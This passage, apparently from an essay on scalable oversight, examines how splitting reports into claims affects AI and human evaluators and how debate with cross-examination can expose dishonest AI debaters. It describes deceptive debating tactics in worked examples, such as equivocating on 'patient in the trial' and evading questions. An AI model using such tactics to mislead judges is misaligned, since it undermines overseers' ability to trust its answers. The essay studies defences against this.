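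The halo effect can't explain all of this, because in one example the scores moved apart when the criteria were judged together. A smaller Qwen model gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together. Separate judging isn't always better either, since a related criterion may draw the evaluator's attention to something it would otherwise miss. With GPT-4.1 as the standard, the two smallest models did slightly better when given the whole list of criteria, and the two larger ones did slightly better when asked about each criterion separately.

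### A misleading quotation

The research organisation Ought had people judge claims about film reviews from short quotations. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". By themselves, "kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The full review makes this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate.

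Ought found many false claims like this and described the pattern as follows, where S is the claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text:

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The odds fall from better than 3 to 2 in favour to worse than 9 to 1 against. By Bayes' rule, the rest of the review must be at least 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

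A second person could add quotations to rebut the claim, but 200 characters were often too few to undo the first impression. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of about 5,000 characters, and the second person could quote the review but not explain it.

Both probabilities can be reasonable. If 100 reviews contained the same two quotations and 60 of them were about films with high-school activists, an evaluator who saw only the quotations should answer 60%, even though this review is one of the other 40. That assumes the quotations are a fair sample, but someone chose them to support the claim, and a person defending a false claim will look for the most misleading words available. An evaluator who knows this should give the quotations less weight.

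### When a difference is an inconsistency

Whether two different answers are inconsistent depends on what changed. Shuffling a list of criteria or rewording a question without changing its meaning provides no new evidence about the passage, so the answer should stay the same. Replacing "she" with a name can change the claim, in which case the two answers are about different claims. The full film review is new evidence, and an evaluator who goes from 0.6 to 0.1 after reading it is reasoning well. Other people's replies and related criteria are harder to classify, because they may help the evaluator notice a real problem or merely influence the answer.

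Evaluators who see different evidence can reach different judgements without either making a mistake. A claim can be likely given two quotations from a review but unlikely given the whole review. These judgements contradict each other if a system records them without the evidence they were based on. Ought asked its participants how likely a claim was given certain quotations, but its aggregation rule recorded only whether each step of the argument was likely to be valid.

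Voting can make this problem worse. Suppose three evaluators see only the quotations and answer 0.6, while a fourth reads the review and answers 0.1. The majority accepts the claim and the average is 0.475, yet the other three would probably also answer 0.1 if they had read the review. Averaging helps when evaluators have the same evidence and make independent errors, but here the three who haven't read the review outweigh the one who has.

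The same thing could happen in the drug trial. Suppose an appendix links half of the dropouts in the drug group to side effects, but the evaluator on the benefit path sees only the dropout paragraph and calls it adequate. If the system reuses this judgement on the safety path, the safety assessment will not take the appendix into account. The system could instead record what the evaluator saw and reuse a judgement only where the evidence is the same, but it would then need many more judgements.

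*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes counting missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict on a claim. A claim that refers to a court decision without naming it is good enough for fact-checking if it could plausibly mean only one decision. By this standard, two evaluators' answers can be interchangeable even when they saw different material. But someone has to examine the missing context to find out whether it would change the verdict, and splitting the task was meant to spare each evaluator from reading it.

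## How the choice of cuts changes the judgements

Before anyone can judge the parts of a report, someone has to decide where to divide it. Suppose the drug company's report includes this passage on side effects: "No patient who completed the trial had a serious side effect. Six patients left the drug group because of liver problems." Suppose also that every question in the tree is a critical item, so one failure is enough to reject the drug.

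If the cut falls between the sentences, one evaluator checks whether nobody who completed the trial had a serious side effect, and another checks whether the investigators explain why patients left. Both are true, so both leaves pass and the system approves the drug. If the sentences stay together, a single evaluator decides whether they show the drug to be safe. This evaluator notices that the patients with liver problems left before the end, and that this is the only reason nobody who finished had a serious side effect, so the leaf fails and the system rejects the drug.

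Both divisions cover the whole passage, and every evaluator answers its questions correctly. The verdicts differ because no evaluator is asked how the sentences relate to each other when the passage is cut between them.

An evaluator who judged the entire report at once might miss the liver problems. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but each cut may separate a statement from its qualification and adds another judgement that could be wrong.

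### What a cut can lose

Most of the evidence comes from studies of fact-checking systems that split a text into short claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) looked at cases where the evaluator was right about the whole text but wrong after the split. Some splits dropped important details, or links such as cause and contrast. Others replaced names with vague references, repeated the same point in several claims, or changed the meaning.

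The errors depended on the splitting method. FActScore's method, designed to produce the smallest possible claims, often broke simple facts into too many pieces. VeriScore's method, designed to keep only checkable claims, more often left out context. In a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, VeriScore's method dropped the statement that the fighter's success would depend on how it performed in combat. FActScore's method kept the statement as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", but left out what it was a factor in.

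Better cuts can recover the accuracy lost by splitting a response. Hu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of an evaluator's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. On 184 ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it judged each response whole and 57.9% when it judged the pieces produced by FActScore. When a model first checked FActScore's split for errors and revised it, the score rose to 67.0%, which is 1.7 points higher than judging each response whole.

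Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, describe a system that checks and repairs splits before anyone judges the claims. One of their examples splits a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. One of the resulting claims is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check on its own. CREDENCE's main test for lost information requires every name, date and number in the original to appear in at least one claim. This split passes because Einstein's name is in the other claim, so a separate test has to find the pronoun and restore the name. Tran and colleagues require a perfect score on the main test because losing one name or date can reverse a verdict. They also show that a model asked to repair its own split may create new multi-part claims while fixing old ones.

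Losing the connections between facts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues had AI models solve mathematics problems in four steps, each of which received only the previous step's output. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of 200 problems this way, 55.5% when every step also received the original problem, and 79.5% when it solved each problem in a single step. Much of the loss occurred because steps listed the numbers in a problem but not how they were related. In a three-step version, an instruction to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. Solving a problem differs from judging a text, so the effect may differ in size for oversight. But a similar loss occurred in the drug report, where the evaluators saw every fact but no one saw how one fact affected another.

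*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved fact-checking only when each part came with evidence for that part. When the evaluator got the same evidence for every part, splitting brought no reliable improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

Too few cuts can also produce wrong verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a system treated a complex claim as a single unit, the evaluator tended to accept the whole claim on evidence for only part of it. For example, an evaluator might accept the claim that a drug is safe and effective after finding good evidence only that it is effective. If the evaluator judged safety separately, it would find that the evidence for safety was missing.

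### One text, several scores

Different cuts can change a score even if evaluators judge every piece correctly. FActScore is also a measure of accuracy, namely the share of a text's claims that a source supports. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate several ways of splitting the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so a perfect evaluator would give these scores:

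| Claims after splitting | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The score of 100% comes from leaving out most of the sentence. The other two splits cover the whole sentence, but in the one with larger claims, each false detail makes a true detail in the same claim count as false.

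Wanner, Ebner and colleagues compared methods of splitting text into claims, using biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that were faithful to the original text, and the finest produced 42.3. Accuracy scores for the same biographies varied with the method, and the finest method gave lower scores than most others. Some methods also repeated facts across claims, so one error could make several claims false.

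The researchers favour methods that produce many small, faithful claims. Such claims help locate errors, since a small false claim shows exactly what is wrong. But the percentage of claims found to be correct is not necessarily the text's true accuracy, because counting claims gives a trivial detail the same weight as an important one. Evaluators also may not judge the smallest claims best.

### How small the pieces should be

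Hu and colleagues explain the effect of splitting with a simple formula:

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A(whole) is the evaluator's accuracy on the undivided text and A(parts) is its accuracy on the smaller claims, both with good evidence and no splitting errors. The term e is the chance that a search for evidence misleads the evaluator when it judges the whole text. E is the corresponding loss after splitting. It is usually larger because it includes splitting errors and a separate search for every claim.

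Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. If splitting raises a weak evaluator's accuracy from 60% to 80%, its final accuracy rises from 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% to 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. The same cuts might raise a strong evaluator's accuracy only from 90% to 94%, and its final accuracy would then fall from 85.5% to 79.9%.

The experiments partly fit this pattern. FActScore's method split sentences from Wikipedia into about four claims each. This raised balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% for a weak fact-checking model, AlignScore, but lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% for a stronger one, MiniCheck. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's results, although it made checking about two to four times as expensive. The splitting method matters as well as the evaluator's strength. On the ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o-mini lost 7 points when FActScore's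 method made about nine claims per response, but gained 2 points when VeriScore's made about five.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of claims directly, using combinations of one to nine sentences from another chatbot's responses. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence texts, it was 0.68 without splitting, rose to 0.79 with two claims, and fell back to 0.68 with nine. Hu and colleagues did not measure E separately, so the results fit their formula but don't show how much of the drop in F1 came from bad splits and how much from poor searches.

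Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that evaluators differ in the size of claim that suits them. They defined a claim's atomicity as follows:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and one with four facts has an atomicity of 2. When both models could look up evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a version of Google's T5 trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities a model gives to "true" and "false". Lu and colleagues used this measure because the newly created claims had no labels, and because it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) on labelled claims.

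They then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewarded it when splitting made the evaluator more confident. On claims from the search engine Perplexity that contained two or four facts, the trained method was on average 12 percentage points more accurate than existing methods. The results were much worse on ChatGPT's claims, which were harder to check. On those with four facts, the trained method produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods compared, in all three ways of running the evaluator. In one of them, its accuracy was 51%, while every other method reached at least 80%. Choosing cuts to raise the evaluator's confidence may therefore make it more confident in wrong judgements.

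### Fitting the cuts to the evaluator

*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) addresses the same problem with DecoVal, a system that estimates how reliably an evaluator can judge each possible piece. DecoVal is for checking database queries that an AI model writes to answer questions about a company's data. A person or another model must decide whether each query answers its question. DecoVal divides the query into blocks and gives each block its own question and a description of the data it receives from other blocks. The evaluator assumes these descriptions are right while judging the block. The aggregation rule accepts the query only if every block passes.

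Code has an advantage over English because a program can check whether the pieces still recombine into the original. DecoVal considers only divisions whose blocks recombine into a query with exactly the same results. If the questions given to the blocks also fit together, any wrong query has at least one wrong block, which a perfect evaluator would find. But a language model writes the questions, and nothing guarantees that they fit. In the drug report, the questions for the cut between the two sentences do not fit together, because both can have favourable answers even though the drug is unsafe.

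To choose among the possible divisions, DecoVal uses a profile of what the evaluator can handle. The profile might set a threshold of two joins, where a join is an operation that combines two tables. With the default settings, a block with four joins exceeds the threshold by 100%, which halves its estimated reliability. If DecoVal cuts it into two blocks of two joins each, neither exceeds the threshold. DecoVal scores the whole division as

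U = e^(−μn) × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

where n is the number of different blocks, each F is the estimated reliability of one block, and μ is the cost of an extra judgement. Considering only the joins, the cut raises the product of the reliabilities from 0.5 to 1. Further cuts could not raise it and would only add judgements. The estimate for a block also falls if its output means little by itself, such as half of a condition.

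A cut can expose an error. For example, suppose a query should find orders whose quantity is far below the average for the part ordered, but it uses the average over all parts instead. The whole query still looks plausible. When the average is calculated in a separate block, the question for that block specifies the average for a given part, and the evaluator can see that the code never takes a part as input.

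In a test with 20 students who knew the query language, each student judged one query whole and another divided into blocks by DecoVal. When the query was wrong, the students caught the error in 4 of 11 judgements of whole queries and 10 of 11 judgements of divided ones. When the query was correct, they accepted it in all six judgements of each kind. The difference in catching errors is large, but it comes from only two database questions. Wrong queries also took longer to judge in blocks, with a median of 931 seconds against 486 for whole queries, partly because the students had to judge every block even after they had found an error.

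The gains were smaller for AI evaluators. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged 305 queries, 243 of them wrong. It rejected 61 of the wrong queries when it judged them whole and 97 when it judged them in blocks. But judging in blocks gave it more chances to reject each query. When it judged each whole query as many times as there were blocks, and a single rejection was enough, it rejected 83 of the wrong queries. So 22 of the 36 additional rejections could have come from repetition alone, and the other 14 are better evidence that the blocks were easier to judge. It wrongly rejected 6 correct queries when it judged them whole, whether once or repeatedly, and 8 when it judged them in blocks.

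Smaller blocks mainly made the system stricter. When queries were divided into about eight blocks instead of judged whole, the three AI evaluators caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the errors but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, block size hardly changed balanced accuracy and mostly determined whether the system missed errors or raised false alarms. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear best size, about four blocks per query, where its balanced accuracy was 5.8 points higher than on whole queries.

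The placement of the cuts had a modest effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 62.7% with DecoVal's cuts, 61.5% with the same number of cuts at random permitted places, and 58.1% with cuts that followed the divisions already in the code. The difference of about one point between DecoVal's cuts and the random ones is weak evidence, since there were only 62 correct queries. The random cuts also preserved the meaning of the code. Nothing guarantees this for cuts in ordinary prose, so their placement may matter more. With DecoVal's cuts, the evaluator still missed 13 errors that it caught when it judged the queries whole, and some of these errors concerned how the steps fitted together.

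### Noticing what is missing

An evaluator can confirm every statement in a text without noticing that the text leaves something out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this by giving AI evaluators a question, a reference answer and another answer to judge. The evaluators decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all, and an incomplete answer counted as only partly supported. One method split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. Another judged the answer as a whole against a list of criteria, including correctness and completeness. A third split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, and a fourth split both.

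On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers, Zhang created 200 incomplete answers by keeping only half of the correct ones. The evaluators recognised the following shares of them as incomplete:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Judge the answer whole | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
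| Split both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Splitting the reference into a list of what the answer should contain worked best, because each omission then shows up as a failed check. Judging the answer whole worked better than splitting it, which is evidence against the common practice of breaking up the text under review. The exception was spotting popular misconceptions, where the error is in something the answer says. On that task, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole.

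The instructions for judging whole answers mentioned completeness, while those for splitting answers did not. This may explain some of the gap, although whole-answer judging still did better in a smaller test with several rewordings, including one that asked the splitting evaluators about completeness. The standard of completeness also matters. When Zhang labelled 60 items by hand and was more forgiving of omissions, splitting the answer did slightly better for every model.

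Recursive oversight often has no reference answer to split, so someone has to list what a report should cover, and evaluators may overlook whatever isn't on the list. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on grading criteria, Chen, Han and colleagues warn that telling evaluators what to consider also gives them permission to ignore everything else. They cite a benchmark of legal work in which scores based on criteria had a correlation of 0.150 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for comparisons between pairs of answers.

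People have the same difficulty. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The diagram listed problems with the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition and engine, then vandalism, then all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

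Other people saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so these causes now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the estimates from the full diagram, the share of failures in that category should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. People had spread most of the missing failures over the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. If the drug trial's tree had no question about patients who left, a catch-all question about other flaws might do little to make up for it.

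Splitting a category can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If a general description A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then under the theory s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the possibilities tends to raise the total because it reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook, or makes those cases more vivid.

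Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students estimated a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the students considered accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true figures were 92% and 8%, so splitting moved the estimate for natural causes towards the truth and the one for unnatural causes further from it. Similarly, whoever designs the drug trial's tree could make harm seem more likely, without adding any evidence, by asking separately about the liver, the heart and the kidneys.

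## Ambiguous terms and cross-examination in debate

Debaters choose how to split up the question, and one of them may do so dishonestly. The drug company's report contains the sentence "No patient who completed the trial had a serious side effect." Alice, who is arguing for approval, might shorten this to "No patient in the trial had a serious side effect, so the drug is safe."

If Bob objects that the first part is false, Alice can reply that "patient in the trial" means someone who completed it. If Bob instead objects that the drug might still be unsafe, Alice can reply that the phrase means everyone who took the drug. A drug that gave none of them a serious side effect looks safe. Each reply works only if nobody compares it with the other, and a judge who follows a single path hears only one of them.

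Arguments like Alice's have a simple form:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore, Y is true.

The argument fails if no single meaning of X supports both steps:

| Meaning of "patient in the trial" | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who completed the trial | Yes | No |
| All patients who took the drug | No | Yes |

A judge can correctly accept either step, using the meaning that Alice gives for it, and still reach the wrong verdict.

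### Primes and an iceberg

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019 (*Writeup*, 2020). People played AI debaters and argued about physics puzzles in front of a non-expert judge. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within 10 minutes. At first, even very capable judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject.

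The researchers then made the debates more structured. Each debater supported a position with a few short claims and objected to the other's claims. Each later round dealt with one disputed objection from the round before, until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. But each round left out some context, and a debater had only 250 characters for an argument, so many phrases became ambiguous. The judge couldn't rule against everyone who used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters used them too.

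Irving and colleagues had used prime numbers to show how well this kind of narrowing can work. Alice says how many primes there are in a large range and in each half of it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again. Eventually only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

This works only if the halves fit together exactly, which a vague word can prevent. There are four primes up to 10, namely 2, 3, 5 and 7. A debater who claims that there are five might say that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the first range includes 5, the argument depends on whether the second does too:

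| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in this range | Are there two? | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because both include 5 |
| Excluding 5 | 7 | No | Yes |

The same trick was harder to spot in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. Here "the iceberg" can mean the ice with the air inside it, or the ice alone. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the ice and air together displace the same amount as before. The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks, but this only makes up for the space the air used to take up below the waterline, so nothing spills.

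The opponent could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and air together if the honest debater denied that water would spill. A single question could settle this ambiguity, but "displacement" and "weight" also had more than one reasonable meaning in that debate. On an unfamiliar subject, clarifying every term might take more text than the judge has time to read. Honest debaters could point out that their opponent had changed the meaning, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably.

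### How cross-examination works

To deal with ambiguity, Barnes and colleagues let debaters question earlier versions of their opponents:

1. The questioner picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy doesn't know about any later moves and can't communicate with other copies.
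3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner can ask again, perhaps ten times in all, and then quote one of the answers to the judge in place of an argument.

The judge reads only the quoted exchange, so the rest of the questioning takes up none of the judge's time.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack. If it excludes 5, the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime. If it includes 5, the honest debater objects that the two ranges overlap. If the opponent later uses the other meaning, the honest debater can quote the copy's answer to show the contradiction.

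In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim that water will spill. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later.

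A debater can give the same false answer every time under cross-examination, which doesn't directly test whether an answer is true. But a consistent false answer gives an honest opponent a definite claim to attack. If both debaters hold the same false belief, neither will attack it.

Language models are easy to question in this way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that one can run several copies of a model, or remove earlier messages from its context and ask it again. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier round when an answer is surprising. The opponent commits to an answer there, and the two replay the debate. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

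### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also increases the range of questions that debate can settle in theory. Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

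NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it includes much more.

Irving and colleagues proved that ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE. In their model, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, while the judge is a fast algorithm, H. Alice wins on a question q if

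there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here x₁ is Alice's first statement, x₂ is Bob's reply, and so on. Every question in PSPACE can take this form. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could try every possible debate in turn and work out who wins.

This limit also leads to ambiguity. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. Alice describes the computer's state at the halfway point, Bob picks the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half until only one step is left after *n* rounds. If the state is too large to write down, Alice can describe it only roughly. Some exact states that fit her description may follow from the start, and others may lead to her false result, but no single state does both. Alice can then defend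 whichever half Bob attacks.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice about individual bits of any state. Suppose that, for each bit, the copies give one answer more than half the time. Together, these majority answers describe one exact computation. Its result is false, so one of its steps must be wrong, and Bob can find that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps he searches.

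Alice must then either stand by the wrong step, which the judge can check, or contradict one of the usual answers. If Alice contradicts one, Bob asks ten fresh copies about that bit. The chance that at least one copy gives the usual answer is more than 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

The same method also works for a proof that is too large to write down, so it extends debate to NEXP. For example, a map might have exponentially many countries, with a short rule that determines which ones share a border. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. Nobody could write down the whole colouring, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour.

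If the copies all use the same colouring and Alice's claim is false, two neighbouring countries must have the same colour, and Bob can show them to the judge. If the copies choose colours at random, Bob can ask several copies about the same country until two of them disagree. *Constraint Logic*, a framework for classifying games by difficulty, shows a similar jump, from PSPACE for two-player games of limited length to NEXP for games between teams with imperfect information.

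### Questioning provers separately

Detectives question suspects separately for much the same reason. Complexity theorists had already studied this idea as multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions powerful provers. The provers may be working together to deceive the verifier, but they can't communicate with each other during questioning. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such proofs can settle any question in NEXP.

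Multi-prover proofs differ from debate mainly in who chooses the questions. A verifier who picked neighbouring countries at random would almost never find a single matching pair on an enormous map. Multi-prover proofs therefore translate the problem into algebra, so that any false proof contains errors in many places. In debate, Bob looks for the matching pair and points it out.

This difference matters when the proof depends on human judgement, which can't be expressed as algebra. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that some of the main theorems about checking powerful provers are false when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person. Competition between provers avoids this problem, but only if the debater looking for mistakes is good at finding them.

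They also use cross-examination in a more practical way. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read when the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates:

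bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three are the gate's output and its two inputs. Alice's written record serves the same purpose as the copies here, because she can't change it after seeing where Bob objects.

### Whether debaters can predict each other

Bob can ask what "the iceberg" means and wait for the answer before deciding what to attack. In a huge argument, however, he can't ask about everything, so he has to know where Alice's answers will go wrong. Barnes and colleagues assume that he will know, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so know the same things.

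A commenter on *Writeup* objected that copies with different jobs would learn different things. If two copies raced to solve separate puzzles, each would focus on its own and know little about the other's progress. Someone replied that both debaters could share a single model's internal calculations, but was unsure about this and even less sure that the general approach would work.

Current models may not predict their copies well. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models were overconfident about winning even when they debated copies of themselves, where their true chance was 50%. This is only indirect evidence, because predicting who will win isn't the same as predicting the answer to a question. The assumption that the debaters are equally able is also controversial. *How to Avoid Debate* calls it possibly unrealistic and develops proofs with a single prover instead.

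Even perfect prediction may not be enough, because both debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt to solve it.

### Whether honest copies agree

Cross-examination could also work against an honest debater whose copies give different answers. The discussion of *Writeup* covered this problem for a version with human teams of two. In that version, Bob answers a question during the debate, and Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part. Alice's team wins if Alice's partner correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. The guess should be easy if Bob has changed a definition to suit the later debate.

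One commenter pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team that expected to lose should demand this test. Another proposed asking yes-or-no questions and having Bob's team lose whenever its two answers differ. But the same commenter noted that Alice could then ask something so obscure that honest partners might disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of the riddle about a tree falling in a forest.

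A reply in defense of the original version was that a person can tell whether a difference matters, whereas an automatic comparison would treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version.

Under the main rules, a debater who gives different answers to the same question doesn't automatically lose, because the judge decides what the differences mean. This makes an obscure question less dangerous, especially if it has nothing to do with the argument. But the questioner can ask ten times and quote only the most damaging answer. If an honest model gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

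On difficult comparisons, the models Yagubyan tested varied much more than this. Repeating a question can therefore expose a dishonest debater but also make an honest one look dishonest. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because the judge could then distinguish one exception among ten answers from an even split.

### Whether the judge can recognise a relevant contradiction

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. Clear evidence that one debater has lied is then enough to decide the debate, so the judge doesn't have to weigh two complete arguments against each other. Both debaters may be lying, but the researchers argue that this doesn't matter as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy.

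A debater caught in a contradiction can still argue that it is irrelevant, as one commenter predicted. In the drug debate, contradictory answers about who counts as a patient could decide the verdict, but a contradiction about the year the trial began probably wouldn't matter. To tell whether a contradiction matters, the judge has to understand how the disputed phrase fits into the argument, and may have seen very little of that argument. Quoting the relevant parts helps, but the debaters choose what to quote. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows more generally that debaters can reach a correct verdict and still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

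AI judges may also disagree about who won. In *When Two LLMs Debate*, the AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers considered it too unreliable to base their main conclusions on. The debate rules warned that contradicting oneself damages credibility, but the figure covers all aspects of the debates, so it doesn't show how well the jury recognised contradictions.

Sometimes the root question is ambiguous. A commenter gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where people can describe how viruses work without deciding whether they count as alive. The question can't be left unresolved when someone has to choose between two actions, such as approving or rejecting a drug. Barnes and colleagues looked for physics questions with one clear answer, but several promising ones had another reasonable answer. Cross-examination can reveal what a debater meant by a word, but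 whoever asks the root question still has to decide what it means.

### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues were also concerned that their method gives a dishonest debater conflicting aims. The debater does better if its copies answer alike, so that it doesn't contradict itself, but also if its opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict its answers. The researchers suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always do better by switching strategies.

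They compare it to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates can't coordinate in secret. A team loses if its members choose different moves. If both members always play rock, they never contradict each other, but a team that always plays paper will beat them. If they choose at random, they are hard to predict but match only a third of the time.

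A short calculation shows that no other mixture works. Suppose each member of a team plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Against a team that always plays rock, this team wins with probability *p*², draws with probability *r*² and otherwise loses. To win at least as often as it loses, it needs

2p² + r² ≥ 1

Teams that always play paper or always play scissors lead to similar conditions, with the letters changed. Adding all three conditions and dividing by 3 gives

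r² + p² + s² ≥ 1

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is possible only if one of them is 1. But then the team always plays the same move, which the other team can beat. So every strategy loses to some other strategy, and the game has no equilibrium.

The calculation applies only to rock-paper-scissors. In a debate, an honest answer might reliably win even if the opponent can predict it, and an honest debater would then have no reason to switch. If honesty doesn't reliably win, debaters could spend training repeatedly learning one misleading definition, learning to attack it and moving on to another.

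Barnes and colleagues also worry about how a model would first become honest. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model that frequently lies has little reason to lie slightly less. A commenter replied that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more will usually be caught first, so the judge would reward the other. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points.

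### What experiments have tested

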